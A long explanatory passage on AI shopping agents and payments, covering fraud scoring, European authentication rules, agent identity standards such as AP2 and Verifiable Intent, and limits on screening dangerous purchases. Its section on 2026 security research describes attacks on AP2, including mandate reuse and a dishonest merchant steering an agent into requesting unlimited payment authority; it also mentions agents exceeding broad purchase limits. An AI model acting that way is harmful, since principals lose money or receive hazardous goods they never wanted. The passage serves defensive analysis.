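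Monitoring is also much better suited to businesses than to private individuals, because a bank can compare a company's spending with its declared trade. A person who makes one small purchase from a hobby supplier has no declared trade to compare it with. The FinCEN advisory was about organisations that buy repeatedly, so it gives little reason to expect that a bank would notice a single order by someone planning an attack.

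It is hard to judge how well monitoring works because the available figures only count reports. FinCEN and OFAC state that FinCEN received about 55,000 suspicious activity reports naming a specific stablecoin between January 2015 and November 2025. Readers cannot tell from this total how many reports concerned real crimes, how many concerned purchases of goods, or whether any came early enough to prevent a delivery.

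### Tracing a payment and stopping an order

A card issuer approves a payment within seconds. A US bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after first detecting grounds for one, and up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. A chemical ordered online usually arrives long before the report is due. Sellers of explosives precursors in the EU have 24 hours to report an order once they consider it suspicious.

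Sanctions screening is faster, because a bank can block a payment to or from a listed person before any money moves. But it works only on names already on a list, and someone making a first dangerous purchase is unlikely to be on one, whether or not they use an agent.

Traceability helps more with deterrence. A person who knows that the card, the bank account and perhaps the conversation with the agent can be traced to them may decide not to place the order. This should discourage people who want to make money from drugs and stay out of prison, but much less so someone who expects to die in an attack or doesn't mind being caught. It doesn't deter an agent that buys without authority, though it gives the agent's provider and principal a reason to set tighter limits beforehand.

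Investigators can also use the payment record from a first purchase to find the buyer before the next one, or to find the supplier's other customers. This may be soon enough to stop a drug producer who needs regular deliveries.

Physical goods leave some time between payment and delivery. When a suspected crime needs urgent attention, US banks must telephone law enforcement immediately in addition to filing a report. They can't tell the seller that a report exists, because US law keeps these reports confidential, so the police would have to contact the seller. The police could do so quickly because the bank knows whom its customer paid. The seller could then find the order and hold the parcel if it had not yet gone out.

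## Fraud scoring and payment authentication

After a customer passes the identity checks, the issuer still approves or declines each card payment. It bases that decision on the authorisation message, a fraud score and, for some payments, whether the cardholder confirms the purchase when asked.

### What the authorisation message contains

The payment message for an online order identifies the card, the amount and the seller, and gives the seller's type of business as a four-digit merchant category code. A substitute number called a token may replace the card number. The message usually also records how the seller got the card details, such as from a form or its own stored records, and any proof that the cardholder has authenticated.

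The information a card issuer receives when asked to approve a payment usually doesn't list the items being bought. Some company cards are a partial exception, because employers want to know what their staff buy. Sellers can send an itemised list for these cards, but they normally send it when they collect the money, after the issuer has approved the payment.

### How a fraud score works

More than one firm may score the same order. The shop, or a fraud company working for it, scores it first and has the most detail about the visit. The card network may add its own score, and the issuer combines what it receives with the card's history.

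Fraud scores draw on three main kinds of evidence. Device data include the browser, the IP address and whether the customer has used the same phone or computer before. Behavioural data include how the visitor types, scrolls and moves through the site. Purchase history includes the card's usual shops, amounts and places, and how quickly one purchase follows another.

A statistical model trained on past payments, including ones that cardholders later disputed, uses this evidence to estimate the chance of fraud. The firm might set thresholds so that it approves orders with low scores, declines those with high scores, and asks the cardholder to authenticate for those in between. Stricter thresholds stop more fraud but also turn away more honest customers.

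Card networks handle online authentication through 3-D Secure. The shop sends details of the payment and the device to the card's issuer, which either accepts them or asks the customer to confirm the payment, often through its banking app. Issuers in the United States can largely choose when to ask, but European law requires them to ask for many payments.

### What an agent removes or distorts

| Signal | What it normally suggests | When an agent orders |
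|---|---|---|
| Device | Whether the cardholder has used it before | May be a provider's server that thousands of customers share |
| Internet address | Whether the buyer is somewhere plausible | May point to a data centre |
| Typing and browsing | Whether a person, and perhaps the usual person, is shopping | Missing from a protocol order; may look like a bot on a shop's website |
| Time and pace | Whether the order fits the cardholder's habits | Less useful, because software can buy at any hour and from several shops at once |
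| Past spending | Which shops and amounts are normal | Less useful if the agent tries many new shops |
| Delivery address | Whether the goods are going to a familiar place | Mostly unchanged |

How much fraud-scoring data a shop loses depends on the agent. Perplexity's Comet runs on the customer's own computer, so the device and internet address may look normal even though the mouse movements don't. A purchase made inside an assistant can hide much more of this data. Payment Expert (2025) warned that merchants may not see the signals they used for fraud checks if the transaction starts and finishes "within the agent's domain".

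False alarms are likely to rise at first because the training data for fraud models comes mostly from human shoppers and includes few legitimate customers who visit 12 shops in a minute. Missed fraud could rise too, because a thief who has taken over someone's account can also use an agent, and device data may do little to distinguish the thief from the owner if both buy through the same provider's servers. Relaxing the rules for agents could reduce false alarms, but it could also let more of this fraud through.

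Banks have a similar problem when customers log in. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026 that banks had detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts. A login by unfamiliar software used to be a fairly good reason to suspect a thief, but it may now come from a customer's own assistant checking a balance.

Criminals can also target the agent. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes counterfeit shops that attract shopping agents with prices far below the market rate. The agent pays with the cardholder's stored card details, which the criminals then use for other purchases. Because the cardholder's real agent made the first payment, a fraud system might not flag it without evidence about the shop.

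Some of these problems should shrink. Fraud models can learn to recognize ordinary agent orders, as they did with phone orders, and delivery addresses and long account histories still help detect fraud. But retraining the models requires knowing which past orders came from agents, and shops often don't know. Signed agent credentials are meant to supply that information.

### What the figures on agent fraud measure

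Visa reported in November 2025 that, by its own figures, malicious bot-initiated transactions had risen by 25% over the previous six months, and by 40% in the United States. Visa gave no starting number and did not say how many of the bots used AI, so much of the increase could come from older, simpler software. The period also ended before most of the growth in agent shopping that Forter recorded in 2026.

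Visa also found that posts mentioning "AI Agent" on criminal forums rose by more than 450%. That shows interest, but almost everyone was talking more about AI agents that year, and the count doesn't measure fraudulent payments.

A survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud prevention, offers some evidence about false alarms. It covered 500 fraud, risk and security managers in the United States and Britain, 40% of them at banks and financial technology firms. According to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*, 48% of respondents let legitimate agent traffic in by default and monitor it afterwards, while 31% block it unless they have explicitly allowed it. About 52% of the banks had trouble telling good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% in other industries.

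The surveyed organisations estimated that blocking legitimate bots cost them an average of $3 million a year each. This estimate is somewhat doubtful because firms that can't tell good bots from bad ones can hardly know how many good ones they block, and the traffic includes agents that only look up information. The survey is better evidence that managers are unsure what to do than of how much money they lose.

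No regulator or independent research group appears to have published a fraud rate or a false-decline rate for agent purchases. A useful study would compare agent orders with human orders of similar value from similar shops. Fraud is easier to measure than false declines, because cardholders eventually dispute payments they didn't make, whereas a declined order leaves no such evidence. To estimate false declines, a payment firm could approve a small random sample of low-value agent orders that it would normally refuse and see how many turn out to be genuine.

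### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. They warned that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests," the banks wrote. Customers worried that an agent might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam, and they did not know who would help them.

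The banks objected to agents that ask for customers' card details and type them into websites. A payment made this way can look as if the customer entered the card number, so the issuer may not know that an agent was involved. The banks also complained that agents might steer people towards payment methods with weaker protections. This concern for customers is fair, but banks also stand to lose business if agents move payments away from cards.

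*Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes further risks. Criminals could impersonate or take control of agents or merchants, and merchants could face a surge in chargebacks. The banks' five principles are transparency, security, protection of privacy and data, consumer choice, and compatibility between platforms.

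Two of the proposals would help fraud systems directly. One would require disclosure whenever an AI agent takes part in a transaction, so that shops and issuers would not have to guess whether one was involved. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) describes the other, an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority they gave, and what happened before and after payment. Such a record could also show investigators why someone wanted a dangerous product, if it kept the customer's own words. But the reported concerns are about customers' money and data, and the banks did not propose using the record to stop harmful purchases.

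Banks may have limited influence over how agents pay. Pizzolato (2026) noted in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that financial technology and payment companies were already pressing ahead. Visa and Mastercard had released products to manage agent risk only days earlier, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026).

### European authentication when nobody is present

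The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication when a payer initiates an electronic payment. Britain kept this basic requirement after leaving the EU. The customer must provide at least two independent proofs from different categories: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, a requirement called dynamic linking.

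Using an agent doesn't remove this duty. The law firm Ashurst explains that strong authentication is required when an agent initiates a payment for a payer or sets up an arrangement for the merchant to collect payments later. An agent can therefore shop alone, but it generally can't pay alone unless one of the exceptions applies.

The simplest solution is to have the human approve the payment. The agent fills the basket, the issuer sends a request to the principal's phone, and the principal sees the amount and the shop's name before approving. Like other confirmation messages, the request protects against unauthorised purchases only if the agent can't answer it. It protects less well against mistakes because it doesn't name the product, so a principal who sees a familiar supplier and a plausible price may approve the wrong chemical.

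A bank can skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30, but must ask for it again once such payments total €100 or there have been five in a row, depending on which limit it uses. A customer can also authenticate once to add a shop to a list of trusted payees, which exempts later payments to that shop. Payment firms with low fraud rates can exempt larger payments they judge low-risk, up to €500 for the firms with the lowest rates. The issuer can still insist on authentication in all these cases.

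The average agent order on Forter's network is $218, which is too large for the €30 exemption but might qualify for the low-risk one. To use the low-risk exemption, a firm must check for abnormal spending or behaviour, unusual device information and an abnormal location. An agent can distort all of these, so a firm that checks properly may send many legitimate agent orders back to the principal for approval.

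Payments that a merchant initiates are treated differently. The customer authenticates when agreeing to the arrangement, and the merchant can collect later payments without asking again. This suits a monthly delivery of cat food, but it is a poor fit for an agent that chooses a different shop each time, because the agent acts for the buyer, who has made no agreement with the new shop. Firms asked about the limits of this arrangement well before agents arrived. *Article 97*, a page of the European Banking Authority's rulebook, lists a 2018 question about merchant-initiated payments with irregular timing or variable amounts.

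The hardest case is a general instruction, such as "find me running shoes for under €150". The principal could authenticate when giving it, but the shop and the final price aren't known yet. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out that the payer is supposed to be made aware of both. The article also raises the question of whether the bank is authenticating the consumer or the authority the consumer has delegated to the agent. The law firm Pinsent Masons raises the same question and adds that it is unclear how the bank should capture consent.

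Legislators haven't settled how to authenticate purchases made by agents. The BRC, the trade association for British retailers, complains in an article that the EU's planned replacement for PSD2 still assumes that a human initiated the purchase. In Britain, a timeline in The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists the Treasury's response on authentication reform and agent payments for the last quarter of 2026, and the financial regulator's detailed rules for 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, each bank has to decide how much freedom to give an agent under rules written for people.

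### A valid card and a dangerous product

Fraud scoring and payment authentication check whether the cardholder authorised the payment. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*, described the merchant's traditional job as working out whether buyers were who they said they were and "whether the card was theirs". A malicious principal who uses their own card passes both checks, and can also provide the password, phone and fingerprint.

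Better fraud detection wouldn't fix this, because a model trained on disputed payments treats undisputed ones as legitimate. Someone who buys a prohibited chemical and receives it has no reason to dispute the charge, so the order enters the training data as a legitimate payment. If similar orders follow, the model may become slightly more likely to approve them.

Fraud checks stop some dangerous purchases by accident. Someone who buys a restricted item with a stolen card, for example, may be caught because of the card. Strong authentication also makes it harder to use someone else's account, so purchases are easier to trace to the buyer. European regulators have generally found less fraud on card payments with strong authentication than without it. This is evidence that authentication protects cardholders, but fraud rates don't measure what cardholders bought.

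The payment system can act against particular kinds of trade, usually through the seller. For example, card networks forbid acquirers to process illegal sales, and issuers can block payments by merchant category code. Several British banks let customers block gambling this way, which works fairly well because almost everything a casino sells is gambling. A chemical supplier or a general marketplace sells mostly harmless goods, so blocking its whole category would stop too many harmless purchases.

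### The dispute over a code for gun shops

A category code can reveal little about a payment. Until 2022, US gun shops shared codes with sporting goods shops and miscellaneous retailers, so a bank couldn't easily tell a payment to a gun dealer from a payment for tennis rackets. Amalgamated Bank asked the International Organization for Standardization to create a separate code for gun shops, and the organisation agreed in September 2022.

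Supporters of the code pointed out that several mass shooters had bought guns and ammunition with payment cards in the weeks before their attacks. They hoped banks would notice unusual spending and report it to the authorities. Opponents feared that banks and the government would use the code to track lawful gun owners.

Visa, Mastercard and American Express said they would adopt the code, but paused in March 2023 as some states moved to prohibit it. California instead required card networks to make the code available by July 2024 and acquirers to assign it to gun shops by May 2025. Colorado and New York passed similar laws, while more than a dozen states banned or restricted the code. Whether a bank can use this signal therefore depends partly on where the shop is.

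Even where it is in use, the code identifies the type of shop, not the item bought. A $900 payment at a gun shop could be for a rifle, a gun safe or winter clothing, and a gun bought from a large general retailer may carry that retailer's ordinary code. The code is more useful for spotting patterns, such as a customer with no previous interest in guns who spends thousands of dollars at four gun shops in a week, but the bank still can't tell whether that customer is a new collector or is planning an attack.

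A seller's merchant category code stays the same when an AI agent makes the purchase, so it still shows what kind of business made the sale. Card networks already have a category for chemical suppliers, but a chemical purchase from a general marketplace will probably carry the marketplace's code instead.

Sellers could send the issuer the contents of the whole basket, which is technically easier with agent checkout protocols because they already put the contents into structured data. But banks would then see which medicines, books and underwear their customers buy. That is a lot of privacy to give up, particularly when the seller already has the information needed to check the order.

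### Why false alarms overwhelm a general search

Suppose a payment company did receive every basket and built a detector for dangerous orders. Suppose also that 100 of 10 million orders are dangerous, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented and probably overstate the detector's accuracy. Fraud models learn from a steady supply of confirmed frauds, but this detector would have very few confirmed dangerous purchases to learn from.

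The detector finds 90 of the 100 dangerous orders. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 orders, which is 99,999 false alerts. If the company applies the detector only to the 50,000 orders in regulated categories, and all 100 dangerous orders are among them, the detector still finds 90 but produces only 499 false alerts.

| | All orders | Regulated categories only |
|---|---|---|
| Orders screened | 10,000,000 | 50,000 |
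| Dangerous orders found | 90 | 90 |
| Dangerous orders missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alerts | 99,999 | 499 |
| Chance that an alert is correct | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 6.5 |
| Review time at five minutes per alert | About 8,300 hours | About 49 hours |

The second case produces fewer false alerts only because the detector checks far fewer harmless orders. To get false alerts down to 499 while still searching all 10 million orders, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.005%, or one harmless order in 20,000.

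The narrower search has two weaknesses. Honest buyers of regulated chemicals probably look more like dangerous buyers than people buying kettles do, so the false-alarm rate may be higher in this group. At 5%, the detector would produce about 2,500 false alerts, and roughly one alert in 29 would be correct, which is still manageable. Some dangerous orders may also fall outside the regulated categories. If 20 of the 100 did, the detector would find only 72.

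Sellers and marketplaces can run the narrow search today because they know what is in the basket, and they can follow up an alert by asking for a licence or calling the business. A bank's fraud team would normally ask the cardholder whether they made the payment, and a malicious principal would truthfully answer yes.

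## Agent identity standards and signed authorisations

A shop can apply special rules to agents only if it recognises them, and a bank can judge an agent's payment better if it knows what the customer agreed to. Card networks and technology companies have developed standards that provide this information with digital signatures. It helps to separate four questions about an agent's order:

- Which agent is this?
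- Who answers for it?
- What did its principal authorise it to do?
- Is this buyer entitled to this product?

None of the main standards covers whether a buyer is entitled to purchase an item. This hardly matters for a kettle, but it determines whether the sale of a restricted item is lawful.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop recognise an agent that Visa has approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent record what a principal has authorised. Know-your-agent (KYA) schemes check who is behind an agent. Three large payment companies are trying to make their KYA schemes work together.

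| Standard | Which agent? | Who answers for it? | What may it do? | Is the buyer entitled to the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, if Visa has approved it | Partly, through Visa's approval | Partly; a label shows whether it is browsing or paying | No |
| AP2 | Partly, through the agent's key | Yes; the principal or an agent provider signs | Yes | No |
| Verifiable Intent | Partly, through the agent's key | Yes; the record starts from the cardholder | Yes | No |
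| Joint KYA framework | Planned | Planned | Mostly left to the other standards | No |

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from a message, as with a stablecoin wallet. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

### How an agent signs a web request

Visa (2025) launched the Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. Shops' bot filters were blocking legitimate shopping agents along with malicious software, and Visa wanted to give shops a way to tell the two apart. The protocol uses HTTP Message Signatures, an existing internet standard for signing web requests.

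Suppose an agent wants to open the page for a pump in an online shop. It prepares the request in two steps:

1. The agent's software writes a short text that includes parts of the request, such as the page's address. It adds the current time, an expiry time, a code it will use only once, a label for browsing or paying, and the identifier of its key.
2. It signs the text with its private key and sends the signature with the request.

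The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, then verifies the request. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes the main checks:

1. The verifier finds the public key that matches the identifier.
2. It confirms that the signature has not expired and that nobody has recently used the same code. This catches a copy of an earlier request.
3. It checks that the label fits what the agent is doing.
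4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and tests the signature with the public key. If someone changed the page's address on the way, the test fails.

VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that shops check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents, so a valid signature shows that the request came from someone holding an approved agent's key. The agent can also send payment details and data on whether the customer already has an account with the shop.

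Agent identity standards and signed authorisations would help with fraud scoring but do much less to check purchases of restricted items. The public code page for Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lists three things a merchant needs to know: whether the agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a specific authenticated user, and whether it carries valid instructions from that user. None of these establishes that the user may legally buy the product.

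The signature doesn't prove that an AI model is acting. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity, just as a program can use a person's password. This matters if Visa or a shop has approved an agent because of how it behaved in tests, since different software could later sign with the same key. Tracing a dangerous order depends more on knowing who is responsible for the key than on knowing what software used it.

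### One purchase through the Agent Payments Protocol

AP2 mainly deals with an agent's authority to make purchases. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a payment mandate shows the firms handling the money that the agent may pay for it. Either kind can be closed, covering one finished purchase, or open, setting limits within which the agent may choose. Older descriptions of AP2 refer instead to intent mandates and cart mandates.

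The principal approves mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, such as a confirmation screen on a phone. This surface must run ordinary, predictable code rather than a language model, because the specification treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment details.

Take the owner who wants a replacement pump for under £80. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes how the purchase would work with the owner present:

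1. The agent finds a pump for £74 and puts it in a basket.
2. The merchant signs the finished checkout, including the item and the price.
3. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and selects a card.
4. The trusted surface displays the purchase. The owner approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate.
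5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant receives the token and the checkout mandate, compares the mandate with the checkout it signed, and starts the payment.
7. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. The merchant and the processor then send signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same hash of the merchant's checkout. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. If the merchant replaced the pump with a cheaper one after the owner approved the purchase, the hashes would no longer match.

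An owner who doesn't want to wait while the agent shops signs open mandates at the start, with limits such as one pump, a maximum of £80 and a list of acceptable shops. These mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. They should expire as soon as practical. When the agent finds a pump, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider each receive the open and closed mandates relevant to them and check that the purchase stays within the limits.

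When an agent places an order in its principal's absence, the merchant can refuse to complete it until the principal returns and approves the finished basket. A seller of restricted items could use this to require human approval.

AP2 lets a merchant accept a mandate signed by an agent provider it trusts, instead of one signed with the principal's own key. The merchant then relies on the provider's assurance that the principal approved the purchase, which is weaker evidence if the provider's systems have failed. AP2 doesn't yet cover an agent that hands its task to another agent.

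### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard and Google jointly developed Verifiable Intent, which overlaps with AP2. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), describes Verifiable Intent in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a record that links a cardholder's identity, their instructions and the agent's resulting purchase.

*Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes the record's several layers. A root credential contains the user's public key. The user then signs a mandate, which contains either the final details of the purchase or the limits within which the agent may act alone. An agent that acts alone produces two further credentials, one with the payment details for the card network and one with the checkout details for the merchant. The mandate includes a hash of the root credential, so nobody can attach the mandate to someone else's identity undetected.

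In the pump example, the network could check that a £74 payment was within an £80 limit without learning what the owner bought. Mastercard calls this selective disclosure. It protects the owner's privacy, but the network then can't use the record to look for dangerous products.

The main safety benefit is probably traceability. If an agent buys something it should not have, an investigator with the records could establish which cardholder authorised the agent and within what limits.

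### What a valid signature cannot show

A signature shows that someone with the right key approved certain data, but not how the data came about. An agent interprets its principal's request, searches shops, reads product descriptions and writes a proposed mandate before anyone signs it. If the agent misunderstands the request, the mandate will contain the mistake and the signature will still be valid.

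A principal who reads the finished basket may catch the mistake. The risk is greater with an open mandate. Suppose a school technician approves "laboratory supplies up to £200" and the agent orders a £40 hazardous chemical that nobody at the school wanted. The order is within the limits, so it passes the merchant's check. Narrower limits would help, but people are likely to write broad ones because the point of using an agent is to avoid specifying everything.

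Signatures are even less informative about purpose. A principal could sign a statement that a chemical is for a school experiment, and the seller could verify that nobody had changed the statement, but not that it was true.

### What security researchers found in 2026

Researchers have found several ways in which an AP2 purchase can differ from what the principal approved, even when nobody forges a signature.

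Someone may use a valid mandate twice or apply it to the wrong purchase. This can happen by accident, since agents often retry failed requests and run several tasks at once. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in an early version of AP2 by comparing two simulated verifiers. The simpler one checked only signatures and expiry times and stopped none of the test attacks. The other also accepted each mandate only once and checked that the merchant and task were correct. It stopped every attack and rejected no legitimate requests, with an average delay of about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second.

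The eBay researchers designed both the attacks and the defence and used a mock shop, so a perfect result is not very surprising. Still, the test shows that two checks that add fairly little overhead can prevent this kind of misuse. Google added protections against it in version 0.2, released in April 2026. One forbids an agent to present a second open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. A faulty agent might ignore that rule, so merchants and payment firms still need to do their own checks.

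Other problems come from missing links between the stages of a purchase. Of the 40 new faults that Jiang and colleagues found in four payment protocols, ten were in AP2. In one case, AP2's software could accept a merchant other than the one the principal had approved, because the records lacked a reliable identifier. In another, a developer could leave out the check that a payment belonged to the final basket. These tests do not show that anyone has lost money.

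Jiang and colleagues went further than most on repairs. For each fault, they added the missing rule to a mathematical model of the protocol. An automated prover then confirmed that the fault could no longer occur and that an ordinary purchase still worked. This is strong evidence that the repairs work in the models, but it doesn't show that companies have installed them. Some developers were still investigating or fixing the reported faults.

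Manipulation before anyone signs is the hardest problem to fix. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight of them high-risk. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A dishonest merchant supplies misleading product terms, and the agent requests authority to pay up to $80 to any recipient. The agent's consent check raises no warning, so the user accepts the merchant's explanation and approves the request. The merchant then charges $80, and all the signatures are valid.

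The attack worked only because an earlier software change had weakened the agent's consent check, so it doesn't show how often real purchases would go wrong. But similar manipulation might change the product instead of the price, so an honest customer could approve an order without realising that the agent had added something hazardous.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that a fixed program, separate from the AI model, compare each mandate with the user's limits. They also want the confirmation screen to show the maximum price and a clear notice when the payee is unrestricted. These changes are sensible, but the evaluation did not measure how well they worked. It covered the threat list, the risk scores and a scanning tool, which found 14 of the 18 threats that the researchers looked for in four test systems.

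The researchers also found that a signed record may name only the marketplace, even if a small trader set the terms and supplied the goods. An investigator tracing the sale of a restricted item would then need the marketplace's records to find the seller. The researchers did not test whether AP2 could stop a prohibited purchase, which its mandates are not meant to do.

### The KYA framework and the standards bodies

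Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced in September that they would try to make their KYA checks compatible. Ant International is a Singapore-based payments company whose Alipay+ service connects more than 50 digital wallets and banking apps. The companies plan to work on three things:

- linking each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation;
- assessing agents against shared security and behavioural requirements;
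- monitoring agents' transactions continuously.

Visa, Mastercard and Ant International will work on a trust framework for AI agents through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. The announcement says they will "explore opportunities to work towards common principles", so the framework is still a plan, not a standard. According to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026), each company will keep its own approval and risk-management processes.

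Linking agents to operators would help most with dangerous purchases. If several sellers receive strange orders from one agent, they need to know whom to contact and who can switch it off. The plan would link each agent to a cardholder or a provider, but a safety system needs both names. Police can use the cardholder's name to find out who was using the agent, and the provider's name identifies the company that can correct its software.

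The certification requirements are harder to assess, because the announcement doesn't say what agents must do to pass. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way to make such claims testable, which is to write a profile for each deployment that covers its model version, tools, permissions and forbidden actions. Evidence could come from the institution's documents, tests in its own environment or an independent assessor, in increasing order of strength. A significant change, such as a new model, could invalidate the profile.

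The proposal is a working draft for financial institutions and doesn't replace checks on legal compliance, but KYA schemes could use its method. For example, before certifying an agent, a payment network could have an independent assessor ask the agent to buy restricted items, and repeat the test when the provider changes the model. The network could then use evidence like that in the Fudan study to decide whether to allow the agent.

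Several bodies are working on the underlying standards. Google has submitted AP2, and Mastercard has submitted Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passwordless login. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments working group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another group on agent authentication.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, finished HTTP Message Signatures in 2024. Web Bot Auth, which applies those signatures to bots and agents, was still a draft in September 2026. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on AI agent standards in early 2026. It also asked for comments on a concept paper about identifying and authorising agents, but does not appear to have finished a standard for agent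 purchases.

### Agents that do not identify themselves

These standards can help only with agents that use them. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains that mandates apply to a purchase through Google's Universal Commerce Protocol only if both the business and the agent's platform support them. Most agent orders on Forter's network go through shops' ordinary pages instead.

Agent providers may also decide to make their agents less conspicuous if websites turn away openly identified ones. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how websites treat automated visitors that openly identify themselves. Three of four large merchants blocked these visitors from their offer pages. In a wider check of 555 merchants' sites, 105 had home pages that neither of two self-identified visitors could read. This was true of 29% of retail sites and 43% of the 35 travel sites.

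Shops might respond better to an agent that Visa or another network has approved. The visitors in the study gave their names and operators but had no such approval, so the study can't show how much a signed identity would help. If shops start admitting approved agents while blocking other automated visitors, more providers will probably register.

Registration doesn't identify unregistered agents. A shop can't treat a missing signature as a warning, because almost all human customers lack one too. Software that analyses visitors' behaviour can recognise some agents but may miss others.

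For restricted items, a shop shouldn't make its strictest check depend on whether it has detected an agent. It could require the same licence or proof of age from everyone. Agent signatures would then help the shop route orders, reduce false alarms and find out whom to call when something goes wrong.

### Privacy and the power of gatekeepers

A signed record of every purchase could reveal a lot about a person's life. AP2 and Verifiable Intent reduce this risk by giving each party only the details it needs, so the merchant sees the basket and the card network sees the payment.

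The agent provider may still see everything. Merchants and payment firms also need to keep records for disputes, but privacy law may require them to delete some of the same data. Aviv and colleagues add that poor implementation could let someone link one person's purchases even when most details are hidden. A regulator could reduce these problems by setting a fixed retention period and requiring a formal legal request before anyone combines the merchant's and the network's records.

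Another risk is that a few companies will decide which agents may shop. Visa controls its registry of approved agents. Ant International uses its own Agent Trust Rating to decide how much autonomy an agent may have. A small developer, or someone who runs an open model at home, may struggle to get approval from companies that also work closely with the largest AI firms. Nawrocki (2026) observes in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation also helps Google stay deeply embedded in the field.

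Supporters can reply that open standards make this less of a problem. Anyone can build software that follows AP2, and a merchant can choose which agent providers to trust. If networks recognise one another's checks, a small provider may have to prove its identity only once. Networks also need some control, because a network that can't suspend a dangerous agent does little for safety.

But shared checks could make a mistaken rejection much more damaging, because a provider might lose access to several networks at once. The companies could limit this risk by publishing their approval criteria, giving reasons for each suspension and allowing appeals to someone outside the network. They could also accept less evidence from small providers, but give them low spending limits and no access to restricted goods. This seems fairer than demanding the same evidence from everyone.

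### Proving that a buyer may have the product

The same technology could show whether a buyer is entitled to a product if a licensing authority, not the buyer or the agent, made the claim. A digital licence could specify the category of product the holder may buy, the maximum quantity or concentration, and the expiry date. It would also contain a public key, and the matching private key would stay on the holder's phone.

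Suppose a licensed buyer's agent puts a regulated chemical in a basket. The purchase could then proceed as follows:

1. The seller's checkout recognises that the product needs a licence and sends a request linked to that basket.
2. The buyer's phone displays the product, quantity and seller. The buyer approves with a fingerprint, and the phone signs the request.
3. The seller checks the authority's signature on the licence and the phone's signature on the request. It also checks that the licence covers the product and that the authority has not revoked it.
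4. The seller records the sale and tells the courier to compare the recipient with the licence holder's photograph.

The agent could deliver the messages but couldn't approve the purchase, because it wouldn't have access to the key on the phone. This would prevent an unauthorised order and give an honest buyer a good chance to notice a wrong one. It would also improve on a scanned licence, which a seller can't verify without contacting the authority. A malicious person with a licence could still misuse the product.

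Businesses need a slightly different credential, because many are allowed to buy regulated chemicals without a licence. A company register could confirm that a firm exists and what trade it is in. The firm could then sign a credential stating that a particular employee is authorised to order chemicals on its behalf. Together these would give sellers much of the information that the EU's explosives precursor rules require them to request about a professional customer. The seller would still have to judge whether the stated use made sense.

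At least one regulated trade already uses something close to signed authorisations. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's Controlled Substance Ordering System lets pharmacies and other registered buyers order tightly controlled medicines electronically. The agency issues digital certificates to the people authorised to place these orders. Before filling an order, the supplier verifies the signature, confirms the certificate is still valid and checks that the buyer may order that class of drug. Only the certificate holder may use the private key that signs orders, so a pharmacy can't simply give it to an AI agent.

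That system serves a closed group of registered businesses, which makes it easier to run than a licence for the general public. Mobile driving licences can already prove a person's age, and the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, supports digital credentials that identify a company and a person's role in it. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and these could hold professional or product licences if authorities issued them.

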